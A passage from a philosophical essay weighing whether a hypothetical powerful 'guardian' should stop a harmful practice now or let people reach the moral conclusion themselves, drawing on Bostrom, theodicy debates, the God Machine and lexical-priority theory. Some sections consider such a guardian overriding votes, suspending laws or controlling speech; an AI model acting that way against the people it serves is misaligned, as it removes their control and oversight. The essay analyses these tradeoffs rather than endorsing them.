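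The model overstates the harm of short delays. Its death rate of one in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year in a world of about 8.2 billion people, more than three times the real number. Actual death rates are lower now and will rise as the people alive today get older. At 0.8% a year, which is roughly right for them over the next decade, the same formula gives a best delay of nearly eleven years instead of 8.1 months.

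Bostrom's model counts waiting as worthwhile only because the risk of catastrophe falls in the meantime. If people waited just to make up their own minds, the model would count a loss and no benefit. If the launch carried no risk, each year of delay would shorten the average person's expected life by about 34 years. A 2.5% chance of missing 1,400 years is equivalent to losing 35 years, less the one year lived while waiting. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years, the loss would be about six months. These figures could be used to measure the harm of waiting, but they don't establish how much harm self-authorship is worth.

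The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's model counts only people alive today and measures their well-being instead of their preferences, although many of them care about future generations. He also doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Above all, he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and he points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

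Bostrom can answer part of this, since he says his models don't by themselves support any policy, but he has no comparable answer about consent. However, a vote would not settle who should bear the harm of the delay. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, because they have less time left or less to lose. If a majority voted to wait, some of those who voted against it would die before the launch. Feinberg's argument wouldn't justify their deaths, because the majority would be deciding for other people as well as for itself.

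### Speed and risk when future people count

Bostrom had earlier given very different advice because he counted everyone who might ever live. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he considered the lives humanity could sustain if it settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. On his most cautious estimate, every second of delay in settling it loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives.

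He concluded that standard utilitarians should put safety first, even though his argument seems to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would use up less than 1% of the time available. Reducing the risk of never settling the stars by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The two papers are consistent. In 2003 Bostrom already thought that utilitarians who prioritize existing people would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age first, and the 2026 paper models that tradeoff.

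The ten million years don't show that moral reflection is worth a long wait either, because the delay is again justified by a lower risk. Reflection could justify such a wait if it made a permanent moral mistake less likely and that mistake would be about as bad as extinction, but reflection would then have only instrumental value. The trillions of lost lives also don't belong in H, because nobody suffers or dies when a possible person never exists.

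### Two years or a hundred

The length of the wait affects the number of expected deaths per author more than most of the other inputs do. With 90% confidence and the original assumption that acting does no harm, 1,800 deaths are expected during two years of AI-assisted reflection, or one for every 5,556 authors. Over a hundred years, the expected deaths rise to 90,000, or one for every 111 authors.

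Expected deaths rise in proportion to the length of the wait only if the practice continues at the same level. Suppose it would have shrunk by 5% a year anyway, perhaps because substitutes were getting cheaper. Expected deaths would then be about 1,750 over two years and 17,900 over a hundred, so the longer wait would allow about ten times as many deaths as the shorter one, instead of fifty times as many. A guardian therefore needs to forecast how the practice will change, as well as how people's opinions will.

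Waiting a century also changes who reaches the conclusion. Nearly all of the original ten million people would still be alive after two years, but almost none would be after a hundred, so their descendants would be the ones to end the practice. The guardian would have spared the original population an imposed conclusion, but they would have died without reaching it themselves. A guardian that waits a hundred years so that people can reach the conclusion themselves therefore accepts 90,000 expected deaths mainly for the sake of people who have not yet been born.

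## Preventing harm while leaving people free to reflect

Allowing these deaths preserves people's chance to reflect only if stopping the killing would take that chance away. The waiting case has so far been set up so that ending the practice today takes away everyone's chance to reach the conclusion. Philosophers have tested similar assumptions in two debates, one about why a good God would allow atrocities and the other about whether it would be right to build a machine that made atrocities impossible.

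### Real stakes and toy freedom

The *problem of evil* is the question of how an all-powerful and perfectly good God could allow evil. In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), the philosopher John Hick answered that God's purpose is to let people grow into good people, not to make them comfortable. He called this growth *soul-making*, and he thought that virtue people develop by facing temptation is worth more than virtue God might have given them from the start. In his view, soul-making requires that people can be harmed, because courage and kindness would otherwise have no point.

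Richard Swinburne makes a similar case about freedom, arguing that a God who let people make only small differences to each other would have given them a toy world and kept the important choices for himself. Swinburne holds that "very serious free will" requires people to be able to do dreadful things, and to have some desire to do them, as Ekstrom (2021) explains in *God, Moral Requirements, and the Limits of Freedom*. The victims gain nothing from the wrongdoer's freedom, so Swinburne adds that it is good for a person to be of use, even by suffering in a way that makes someone else's freedom or growth possible. Ekstrom finds this abhorrent when the people who are "of use" are victims of torture or slavery.

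*Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) quotes a protest against this kind of reasoning from Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov*. Ivan Karamazov describes a couple who systematically abuse their little daughter. People have told him that man needed such things to learn right from wrong. "Why should he know that diabolical good and evil when it costs so much?" he asks. Ivan objects to the suffering involved and to making a child bear it for other people's benefit, though he doesn't say the knowledge is worthless. The same objection applies to the guardian if it lets the practice continue so that ten million people can learn from it.

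### Blocking only the worst

James Sterba's *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019) turns the protest into an argument that God doesn't exist. Sterba claims that a good God would have to meet three requirements, which Ekstrom reproduces. In shortened form they are:

1. Prevent the significant, and especially the horrendous, consequences of immoral actions when this is easy and violates nobody's rights.
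2. Don't permit such consequences just to give others goods that they would morally prefer not to have.
3. Don't permit them in order to give people goods they have no right to, when there are countless unobjectionable ways of providing those goods.

Horrendous consequences happen all the time, so Sterba concludes that there is no such God. He models his requirements on a just state, which limits attackers' freedom to protect the freedom of their would-be victims. The requirements can therefore also apply to a guardian, whether or not Sterba's conclusion about God is right.

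The second requirement bears directly on the waiting case. In that case, people will believe in ten years that the practice was gravely wrong, and they will presumably wish that the victims had lived, even if this had meant that somebody else ended the practice first. If so, a guardian that waits lets the victims die to give people a chance to end the practice themselves, which they will later wish they hadn't received. But this is only a forecast of what they will prefer, and it can't replace a decision they are entitled to make now.

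*Is Theism Incompatible with the Pauline Principle?* quotes a harsher example from Sterba. (The Pauline Principle is St Paul's rule that one should never do evil so that good may come of it.) In the example, parents let attackers brutally assault their children so that other people can develop morally by comforting the children, or so that the children can develop by forgiving the attackers. Hardly anyone would think the parents were justified.

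Sterba wants God to prevent only the worst consequences of serious crimes, so people could still imagine them, plan them and take the first steps. Reichenbach (2021), in *On James Sterba's Refutation of Theistic Arguments to Justify Suffering*, discusses Sterba's example of a bystander who sees kidnappers seize a child. If she tries to help and falls short, God makes the rescue succeed. If she does nothing, the police later stop the car because of a broken taillight and free the child, who is somewhat traumatised but otherwise unharmed. She could have prevented that trauma, so her choice still matters. People would also have plenty of lesser wrongs to learn from.

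Ekstrom asks why God would create people who want to kidnap children at all, since love, knowledge and friendship don't depend on such desires. This is a good objection to Sterba's picture of God, because God decides what people are like to begin with. But the guardian, like a state, has to deal with people as they are. If it tried to redesign their desires, it would take much more away from them than it would by stopping one practice.

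### Would people stop learning?

Reichenbach argues that if God began preventing the worst evils, he would have to prevent them all. How serious a harm seems depends partly on what else people suffer. If God removed all the evils at level 7 on some scale, those at level 6 would become the worst, and a good God would have to remove them too, and so on until nobody could do anything wrong. People would have no reason to help each other, because God would do it better, and they would have no opportunity to develop their characters. They would also lack the knowledge to make moral judgments, because God's interventions would have replaced the natural laws that let them predict the effects of their actions.

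The slide down the scale is the weakest part of this argument. People who have never felt much pain may complain more about a small pain, but a broken promise wouldn't become as bad as murder if murders stopped. Ekstrom objects more fairly that Sterba doesn't say clearly which harms are significant, since a betrayal can also hurt its victim deeply. Some cases will be hard to classify wherever the line is drawn, but killing isn't one of them if the victims' interests count.

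People would be in real danger of losing moral knowledge if interventions were unpredictable. If knives sometimes cut and sometimes went soft, for example, people would struggle to know when they were being careless. But a rule that always stops the same act is as easy to learn as a law of nature, and people can know what the act would do if nothing stopped it. In the waiting case, they would also have records of the killing that had already happened. That knowledge might fade over several generations, which is one reason not to leave a ban in place forever without review.

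Reichenbach's point about motives is stronger. Someone who believes that help always arrives has less reason to take risks for a stranger. In the waiting case, people have little motive to lose at first, because most don't think the victims matter and aren't trying to save them. But after the guardian had ended one wrong, people might rely on it to find the next one and stop looking themselves. A guardian that intervened often would do more of this damage than one that intervened once.

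Reichenbach also presents Sterba with a dilemma. If the harm that God leaves for the bystander to prevent is trivial, she won't develop much character by preventing it. If it isn't trivial, God is allowing evil so that good may come of it, which the Pauline Principle forbids. In another of Sterba's examples, a slave ship sails with its captives, and the French navy later brings it back. Reichenbach, who has visited the slave castles in Ghana, describes captives chained in darkness, with filth up to their knees, before they even boarded, so they would be much more than a little shaken when they returned.

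That is a serious problem for Sterba, who wants his requirements to hold without exception. It is less serious for a guardian, which could allow smaller harms for the sake of people's growth and prevent greater ones. Many harms fall between treading on someone's foot and letting kidnappers take a child. For example, people can learn a lot about honesty by telling a lie that hurts a friend.

### Would the victims agree?

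Another reply to Sterba, from *In Answer to the Pauline Principle (2022)*, is that victims might reasonably consent to their suffering if God had no other way to secure greater goods or prevent greater evils, and if he also compensated them in heaven. The paper's suggested example of such a good is a morally significant form of free will, which God might be unable to protect without permitting serious evils.

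The guardian can't meet these conditions. It can't compensate the dead in heaven, and it can't say their deaths were necessary if people could have gone on reflecting without the killing. Even a victim who cared a great deal about other people's moral growth could reasonably ask the guardian to first try stopping the killing while leaving people free to reflect.

### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, imagined a computer with some of the powers people attribute to God. As they later described it, the machine monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. If someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit murder, torture, rape or something similarly grave, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It doesn't prevent petty theft. Savulescu and Persson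 think interfering with freedom is bad in itself, so it can be justified only by preventing something worse.

John Harris's objection is that people need the "freedom to fall", a phrase from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. He introduced it in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), and Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, defends it against Persson and Savulescu. One way to set out the argument is:

1. To be good, a person must choose not to do wrong, and choose it for reasons. It isn't enough that she happens to do no evil.
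2. She can make such a choice only if she could have chosen wrongly.
3. The machine makes people unable to choose atrocities.
4. So people under the machine can't be good by refraining from atrocities.
5. Losing the chance to be good in this way is worse than the atrocities the machine would prevent.

It would follow that the machine doesn't make the world better. Persson and Savulescu attack the second premise with an example based on the work of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt:

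1. A woman considers the reasons on both sides and decides to do the right thing.
2. Without her knowledge, a mechanism in her brain would have forced her to decide this way if she had been about to decide otherwise. It never has to operate.
3. She decides for exactly the same reasons as someone without the mechanism, who clearly deserves praise.
4. Whether a person deserves praise depends on what actually led to her decision, not on what would have happened in other circumstances.
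5. So she deserves praise even though she couldn't have decided to do wrong.

Harris compares her to someone who isn't free to leave a room because the door is locked, but doesn't know it. Persson and Savulescu reply that this person still stays freely, since the lock doesn't influence her decision. Harris answers that John Locke used this example to show that a person can stay voluntarily and yet lack the freedom to leave. He adds three cases in which he thinks a person has lost something. An official cancels a man's passport, and the man never tries to travel. A seriously ill woman keeps enough painkillers to end her life if she needs to, and the machine replaces them with sugar pills that she never takes. The machine wipes out Harris's Italian while he sleeps, and he dies without having had occasion to speak it.

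He is probably right about these losses, but they don't support his second premise, because a person can lose a valuable option and still deserve credit for what she chooses. His examples also aren't much like the option to commit murder. People have good reasons to want to travel or speak Italian, and neither requires a victim.

Frankfurt's example covers only people on whom the machine never acts. If the machine makes a man forget the murder he was about to commit, he hasn't decided against it for any reason of his own. Since nobody notices the intervention, he and everyone else may believe that he decided against it himself. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* points out that people would then seem unable to give warranted praise, to themselves or anyone else, for refraining from grossly immoral acts. An ordinary lock doesn't have this effect, because someone who tries the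 door finds out what stopped him.

### How much is the freedom to do wrong worth?

Persson and Savulescu also reject the fifth premise. They argue that a right to autonomy doesn't include a right to commit atrocities, and that any good in the freedom to commit them is "vanishingly small" beside the harm to the victims, so preventing that harm is worth the loss of freedom. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes an earlier version of their claim, that the absence of victims would outweigh any loss. The review also quotes David DeGrazia, who warns against exaggerating the value of freedom because moral behaviour matters "independently of how free it is". It quotes Bronstein too, who asks whether moral perfection would be worth losing so much autonomy.

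It is very hard to disagree with Persson and Savulescu when the harm is the torture of a child. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, thinks that even an improved version of Harris's objection has trouble explaining why the freedom to fall should outweigh people's actually behaving morally. But "vanishingly small" is a judgment about extreme cases, and it comes with no method for measuring either side. Persson and Savulescu would allow petty theft, so they must think that freedom is worth some harm, but they don't say how much. For borderline acts, they suggest that an elected assembly could review what the machine prevents, and that the case for preventing an act grows stronger if the act becomes common.

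John Danaher's *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom* (2018) offers an explanation of why the freedom to commit atrocities is worth so little. It argues that moral freedom probably isn't good in itself and works more like a catalyst, magnifying the value of what people do with it. A good deed is better if the person does it freely, and a bad deed is worse. To use invented figures, if freedom doubles the value of a deed, a rescue worth 10 becomes worth 20, and a killing worth −100 becomes worth −200. On this view, a murderer's freedom can't justify allowing the murder, because it makes the murder worse.

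Harris could reply that a passport seems worth having even if it is never used, when there is no act whose value it could magnify. Danaher's view is therefore more convincing about the freedom to do wrong than about freedom in general. If it is right, the freedom of the people doing the killing makes ten years of it worse, unless their ignorance excuses them, and adds value only when they use it to stop.

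The God Machine's power over people may also make them unfree, even if it never intervenes. *Better living through chemistry* applies Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will. Harris also distrusts the machine's judgment. He thinks it would have to be able to think for itself, and that it might convince itself that sight leads people into temptation and make all future children blind.

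The elected assembly is meant to help with this, but Persson and Savulescu put strict limits on it. Some acts, such as killing and torturing innocent people who don't consent, would always be banned, and others would always be permitted. If the members were about to decide otherwise, the machine would interfere with their decision. Persson and Savulescu defend this by saying that democracies make mistakes. But the machine would then be preventing legislators from deciding what the law should be, as well as preventing murders. Deciding on laws is much closer than murder to the kind of reflection the guardian wants to protect.

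### Acting wrongly and thinking for oneself

Being free to act wrongly is different from forming one's own moral beliefs. Someone who is unable to break a law can still think it mistaken, and someone who is free to do as she likes can have her beliefs determined by propaganda. The claim that the freedom lost is vanishingly small concerns only the freedom to commit atrocities, as does Danaher's point about murder. Neither is a reason to think it matters little whether people work out for themselves what is wrong.

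But Frankfurt's argument does apply to beliefs. Suppose the guardian bans the practice, and over several years an author learns more about the beings the practice killed and concludes that killing them was wrong. The ban prevents her from killing them but plays no part in her reasons, so her conclusion is as much her own as it would have been without the ban. It would be less her own if she had stopped defending the practice only because defending it had become pointless.

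Hick's claim about real stakes applies less here. A person may need to face danger to become brave, but she can learn why a practice is wrong from past cases or from similar wrongs that still go on. The objection from domination applies fully, because a guardian that can stop any practice it chooses has great power over people even if it never interferes with their thinking.

### Suspending the practice

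This gives the guardian a third option, which is to suspend the practice for a fixed period, publish its reasons, leave belief and debate unrestricted, and let people review the suspension. The British Parliament did something like this in 1965 when it suspended the death penalty for murder for five years. In 1969 both Houses voted to make the change permanent. Parliament didn't wait for the public to agree, and the suspension evidently didn't decide people's views for them, since surveys continued to find majority support for the death penalty for decades.

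A suspension can be the best choice even on grounds of harm alone. Take the earlier example in which a year of inquiry would settle whether the victims count, and in which imprisoning people wrongly for ten years would be as bad as 5,000 deaths. If that cost is spread evenly, it comes to 500 a year. Leaving the lost medicine aside, the expected harm prevented, measured in deaths, is:

| | 60% confidence | 90% confidence |
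|---|---|---|
| Ban the practice for ten years | 4,000 | 8,500 |
| Wait a year, then ban it only if the victims count | 5,400 | 8,100 |
| Suspend it for a year, then continue only if the victims count | 5,800 | 8,950 |

A one-year suspension is better than waiting because it protects the victims during that year, and better than the ten-year ban because a mistake lasts only one year. Both advantages depend on the inquiry going just as well while the practice is suspended.

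The review is harder to schedule. If people vote after two years, most will probably still think the victims don't count and will bring the practice back. A guardian that accepts the result will have prevented 1,800 expected deaths, at 90% confidence, and will allow another 7,200. If it postpones the vote until the tenth year, it can expect people to keep the ban, and nobody has to die in the meantime, but people will have had no say for a decade.

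Each year the guardian delays the vote, it prevents 900 expected deaths and takes a year of control over the law away from ten million people. So even with a suspension, the guardian must decide how many prevented deaths justify taking away control over one law for a time, though it no longer has to weigh deaths against people's whole chance to reach the conclusion. It can't avoid this decision by holding an early vote and ignoring the result, because people aren't reviewing the law if their vote has no effect.

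### What a suspension still costs

During a suspension, people lose control over the law until they vote, and they lose the credit for ending the practice themselves. The suspension can also affect what they think. Everyone will know the guardian's opinion, and some people will adopt it out of trust or fear. Others may defend the practice more stubbornly because somebody took it away. By the tenth year, the businesses that depended on it will have closed, and young people will never have taken part. Many may vote to keep the ban because they don't miss the practice, without having thought about the victims.

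But some people would have followed the majority anyway, so only the reduction in self-authored conclusions counts against suspending the practice. Suppose, with invented figures, that six million of the ten million would reach a self-authored conclusion if the killing continued, and five million would during a suspension. The suspension then means one million fewer self-authored conclusions. If it lasts the full ten years, it prevents 9,000 expected deaths, so someone who still preferred to wait would have to accept one death for every 111 conclusions. In the original case, where acting took away all ten million people's chance, they would have had to accept one for every 1,111. The comparison leaves out the loss of control over the law, which someone would have to weigh separately.

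### When a suspension isn't possible

A suspension works only if the guardian can stop the harm from outside and people can later reverse what the guardian did. Some harms can't be stopped from outside because they are failures to care about someone. The guardian could tax people to pay for a lonely old man's nursing, but it couldn't make his children love him. If he lacks their love, they have to change their minds themselves.

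In other cases the act that prevents the harm is irreversible. Launching superintelligence might save people from dying of disease, as in Bostrom's model, but nobody could launch it for two years and then vote on whether to go back. Delaying the launch keeps the decision open, but people die during the delay. Suspending a practice can also kill people, for example if the practice is the only source of a medicine they need. A later vote might restore the supply, but too late for patients who had already died.

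The guardian may also be able to stop the practice only by controlling what people say and think. If nearly everyone supports the killing and can do it secretly at home, enforcing a ban might require placing informers in every family and censoring anyone who explains how to avoid detection. The guardian would then have to choose between letting the killing continue and suppressing the debate that might have led people to reject it.

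## Giving one side absolute priority

When the guardian can't both stop the harm and leave people free to reflect, it has to choose between their reflection and the victims' lives. The simplest rule gives one of them lexical priority, so the other matters only as a tie-breaker.

Such a ranking can be strong or weak. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) call a good X *strongly superior* to a good Y if any amount of X is better than any amount of Y. X is *weakly superior* to Y if a large enough amount of X is better than any amount of Y.

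If self-authorship is strongly superior to saving lives, the guardian must let any number of victims die so that one person can reach a conclusion herself. If it is only weakly superior, a few deaths might outweigh one person's conclusion, but no number of deaths could outweigh the conclusions of enough people, perhaps a million. In the waiting case, ten million people would reach their own conclusions, so the guardian must wait under both versions, even if the practice kills a million beings a year instead of 1,000. Both versions therefore fail the test for fanatical deference to process.

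### Newman, Ross and Rawls

Serious thinkers have held absolute rankings, though not quite this one. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) reports that Cardinal Newman thought a single venial sin (a minor one, in Catholic teaching) worse than any amount of worldly suffering. But sinning is different from failing to think for oneself. If people are to blame for the practice, ten more years of it means many more sins, so by Newman's ranking the guardian should end it at once. If their ignorance excuses them, the ranking still gives no reason to protect their reflection. It would support waiting only if the guardian had to sin to stop the practice, for instance by lying.

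The philosopher W. D. Ross came a little closer in *The Right and the Good* (1930), in a passage that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz quote. He thought it likely that "no amount of pleasure is equal to any amount of virtue". People who stop killing because they see that it is wrong show some virtue. But death deprives a victim of much more than pleasure. If the victims are people, it also deprives them of any virtue they would have developed, and Ross's ranking gives no reason to prefer the virtue of those who stopped killing to that of their victims. He also held that people have several independent duties, including one not to harm others, so his ranking of goods doesn't by itself decide what anyone should do.

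John Rawls's ranking is the most relevant of the three. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981), he gives "absolute weight" against the public good to a list of basic liberties: freedom of thought and liberty of conscience, the political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights covered by the rule of law. A government may not deny a group political rights because its members would block policies the economy needs. It may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of other basic liberties. It may also regulate how people use their liberties, for example by making them speak one at a time, but it may not ban the doctrines they want to argue for.

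Rawls defends this priority by appealing to two "moral powers", the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes a life worthwhile. People need the basic liberties to develop and use these powers, so Rawls's theory gives a reason to let them work out their own moral views.

Rawls's theory protects people's freedom to think, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody will act on a moral conclusion before they reach it. If the guardian bans the killing and leaves people free to argue about it, their freedom of thought is intact, though they may lose political liberty if the ban overrides their vote. Whether Rawls's rule forbids overriding the vote depends on who the victims are. If they are people, the integrity of their persons is also one of the basic liberties, so the guardian may be able to limit the voters'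 political liberty to protect it. If they are animals, they don't have the moral powers that make someone an equal citizen. Preventing their deaths would presumably count as part of the public good, and the guardian would have to respect the vote however many of them died.

### Putting the victims first

Under the opposite ranking, the guardian would end the practice to prevent the 9,000 expected deaths. But the guardian would also end it to prevent one slight injury, so this ranking fails the test for complete disregard of autonomy.

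A more plausible ranking puts only extreme suffering first. *Lexical priority to extreme suffering* (Vinding, 2022) defends views on which preventing extreme suffering takes precedence over preventing mild suffering. Someone who also ranked preventing extreme suffering above self-authorship could, in principle, accept a slight injury so that people could reach moral conclusions themselves. But she would have to end this practice if that prevented a single case of extreme suffering, however many people lost their chance to reflect.

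She would also have to act on very small risks. Vinding points out that beings who seem to be suffering mildly may be suffering extremely, and he recommends weighting such possibilities by their probability. In his example, someone can help either a billion small beings, each with a 10% chance of being able to suffer extremely, or a million larger ones, each with a 51% chance. He favours the small beings, because the expected number able to suffer extremely is 100 million, compared with 510,000 for the larger ones. By the same reasoning, a cut finger with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an agonising infection counts as a millionth of an expected case of extreme suffering. If extreme suffering always comes first, even this outranks ten million people's reflection, so in practice this ranking can fail the same test.

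Vinding denies that his view leads to a narrow focus on suffering. He argues that reducing extreme suffering requires many kinds of knowledge and includes indirect work, such as improving people's values and their ability to cooperate. He doesn't mention autonomy there, but the argument could give it great instrumental weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that the practice causes 1,000 cases of extreme suffering a year, so a ban today would prevent 10,000 cases in ten years. Suppose also that a ban people hadn't chosen would be 20 percentage points more likely to collapse later, and that the practice would then return for a century. The added risk amounts to 0.2 × 100 × 1,000 = 20,000 expected cases, more than the 10,000 prevented, so a guardian that cared only about extreme suffering should wait.

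This is a good reply to the charge that such a guardian would always ignore people's reflection. But the guardian gives self-authorship no weight of its own, and would impose the ban to prevent even a single case if the ban were certain to last. Vinding also notes that ranking extreme suffering above mild suffering leaves room for other evils, such as rights violations, to have equally high priority. Someone could add the loss of self-authorship to these evils, but she couldn't use the ranking to choose between that loss and extreme suffering.

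### When the guardian isn't certain

Rankings of either kind become harder to apply when the guardian doesn't know what its actions will do. Suppose it gives absolute priority to not pre-empting people's judgement, which means settling a moral question that they would otherwise have settled themselves. It is thinking of publishing photographs of the practice, and there is some probability p that people will react by adopting its view without thinking. Huemer argues that anyone who holds an absolute ranking has three possible policies for such cases:

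- *Zero risk tolerance*: never intervene if p is above zero.
- *Maximal risk tolerance*: intervene for a large enough benefit unless p is 100%.
- *A risk threshold*: intervene for a large enough benefit if p is below some limit, and never if it is above.

With zero risk tolerance, the guardian could say almost nothing, since even a truthful answer to a factual question might lead somebody to stop thinking. Maximal risk tolerance would make the priority useless, because it would rule out only actions that were certain to replace people's judgement, and hardly anything is completely certain. A guardian that was 99% sure its propaganda would do this could still use it if it saved enough lives.

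A risk threshold looks more sensible, but it gives strange results when the guardian does more than one thing. Suppose the limit is 10%, and two interventions each carry an independent 8% chance of pre-empting people's judgement. Each would save thousands of lives, so the guardian may carry out either of them. The chance that at least one of them pre-empts people's judgement is

1 − 0.92² = 15.4%,

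so it may not carry out both. This breaks a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do each of two things whether or not you do the other, it should be right to do both. The principle allows for cases in which the two actions interfere with each other. For example, cutting either of two wires might defuse a bomb, while cutting both would set it off. But the guardian's interventions don't interfere with each other, since each has the same risk and saves the same lives whatever happens with the other.

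One reply is that the limit applies to the combined risk of everything the guardian does. If each intervention carried a 0.1% risk, the guardian could make 105 of them, but the 106th would take the total above 10% and so be forbidden, however many lives it saved. Huemer makes the same point about criminal courts. Even if courts convict only on overwhelming evidence, they will almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials, so a limit on the total risk would forbid nearly any system of criminal justice. If each juror instead counts only the trials she has taken part in, the evidence needed to convict will depend on who is on the jury.

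Another reply is to limit the risk to each individual. Huemer's counterexample involves a soldier choosing whom to kill, but it also applies to the ten million authors. Suppose nobody may face more than a 10% risk of having her judgement pre-empted. The guardian may not then show one person a film that has a 10.1% chance of indoctrinating her. But it may divide the ten million people into ten equal groups, choose one at random and indoctrinate everyone in it. A million people are certain to lose their own judgement, even though each person's risk before the draw is exactly 10%.

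Forbidding only *intentional* pre-emption doesn't avoid the problem of setting a probability limit, even though a guardian can be surer of its intentions than of its effects. Suppose it intends to pressure a man into agreeing but doesn't know whether he has already made up his mind. If the rule protects only people who are still thinking, it needs a limit on how likely it can be that he is one of them. That limit must again be zero, maximal or intermediate, and these options have the same problems as before.

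Huemer's solution is to give up infinite weights. If breaking a rule has a finite weight W, a probability p of breaking it has weight p × W. Suppose that pre-empting ten million people's judgement would be as bad as 10,000 deaths. An 8% chance of doing so would then be as bad as 800 deaths, and a 15.4% chance as bad as about 1,540. There is no jump at 10%, but the guardian now has to decide how many deaths would be as bad as pre-empting people's judgement, which the absolute ranking was supposed to make unnecessary.

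### Ignoring negligible risks

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that absolute rankings can give satisfactory guidance under risk if their defenders borrow more from decision theory. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, sets out the proposal and develops his own version.

Both of them want to avoid treating the higher-ranked loss as infinitely bad. If it were, any chance of it would also be infinitely bad, so an intervention with a 20% chance of pre-empting people's judgement would be no worse than one with a one-in-a-million chance. Lee-Stronach gives each option several scores and compares options by their first scores, using later scores only to break ties. The table uses invented figures, with −1 for certain pre-emption, and assumes that either intervention would prevent all the killing.

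| Option | Score for self-authorship | Score for expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −9,000 |
| Intervene with an 8% risk of pre-emption | −0.08 | 0 |
| Intervene with a 0.001% risk of pre-emption | −0.00001 | 0 |

The safer intervention now ranks above the riskier one, as it should. But waiting ranks above both, because its score of 0 is higher than −0.00001, and the 9,000 deaths are never considered. Lee-Stronach therefore also lets people ignore risks below some very low limit. If the limit is 0.01%, the safer intervention's score for self-authorship becomes 0. It then ties with waiting on that score and ranks higher overall because fewer people die.

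Smith shows that a limit of this kind depends on how people describe the outcomes. In an example based on his, someone wants to pick a pill for a friend's headache from a pile of ten million, ten of which are poisoned. Under the theory, she may ignore any outcome with a chance below one in five million. The chance of picking a poisoned pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if she lists the ten poisoned pills as separate outcomes, each has a chance of one in ten million, so she may ignore them all. If she also lists each harmless pill separately, she may ignore every outcome, and the theory gives no answer.

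To avoid this, Lee-Stronach compares each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome, so at least one outcome always remains to be considered. But the result still depends on how the outcomes are described. If she lists the poisoned pills one by one and the harmless ones as a group, each poisoned pill is again unlikely enough to ignore.

Smith suggests judging whether a risk is negligible by how much explanation the outcome would need, rather than by its probability. If a sober driver in a car in good condition has a fatal accident on a short trip to the pharmacy, something unusual must have happened, such as a brake failure. But picking a poisoned pill at random needs no special explanation, however few pills are poisoned. So a person may ignore the risk of the drive but not the risk of the pill. Listing the pills separately doesn't change this.

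Smith acknowledges that his theory can still give different answers for rough and detailed descriptions of the same case, although it settles on one answer once the description is detailed enough. He also finds it troubling that a *likely* outcome could count as negligible if it needed enough explanation. The theory also has an awkward result for the guardian. If the guardian broadcasts its conclusion to ten million people, some of them will believe it without thinking. Because this needs no special explanation, the risk of pre-empting somebody's judgement is never negligible. If any such loss has absolute priority, the theory does not permit the guardian to broadcast, however many lives that would save.

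Lee-Stronach's limit faces a different problem. According to Smith, he accepts that it can vary with what is at stake. That is sensible, but it means the priority is no longer absolute. If the guardian may run a larger risk of pre-empting people's judgement because more lives are at stake, then how much self-authorship to risk depends partly on the number of deaths.

Even if one of these theories works, it only makes the ranking usable under risk. When the guardian knows that acting will pre-empt people's judgement, it must still wait under both theories, however many people die. Smith says he isn't trying to show that anything really has lexical priority.

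### One hint at a time

An absolute ranking also needs a boundary between the conclusions that have priority and those that don't. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a general result about goods that differ by small steps, which suggests that there may be no plausible place for that boundary.

Suppose 100 small hints separate a conclusion people reach with no help from one that somebody dictates to them. At 46 hints they still do a good deal of the thinking, and at 100 they only have to repeat the answer. Suppose also that a dictated answer has some value, since it is at least true, and that people can compare any two groups of conclusions. The argument is then:

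1. For any number of conclusions that people reach with a given number of hints, some larger number that they reach with one more hint would be at least as good.
2. So some number of conclusions with one hint is at least as good as ten million unaided ones, some larger number with two hints is at least as good as those, and so on.
3. So some number of dictated answers is at least as good as ten million unaided conclusions.

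Someone who thinks that no number of dictated answers could be as good as ten million unaided conclusions has to reject the first step. Somewhere in the series, say between 46 and 47 hints, enough conclusions of one grade must be better than any number of the next. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this weak superiority. But it is hard to believe that one small hint could matter so much.

A defender might put the boundary at the hint that reveals why the practice is wrong. That is the best place for it, because someone who finds the reason herself does something that someone who is told it doesn't. But even the reason can be revealed gradually, through a question, then a comparison, then half of the explanation. People can also grasp a reason to different degrees, as Hills's account of moral understanding suggests.

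A more technical defence is that the argument rules out a series with no weak superiority between neighbours, but not one with no *strong* superiority between them. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that the good at the top of a series can be strongly superior to the good at the bottom even though no good in it is strongly superior to the next. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* uses this result to defend absolute rankings of suffering, which face a similar argument about a series of harms, each slightly milder than the last. The philosopher Simon Knutsson adds that whether such arguments are valid depends on exactly how "at least as good as" carries over from one step to the next, and he finds most versions that would make them valid problematic.

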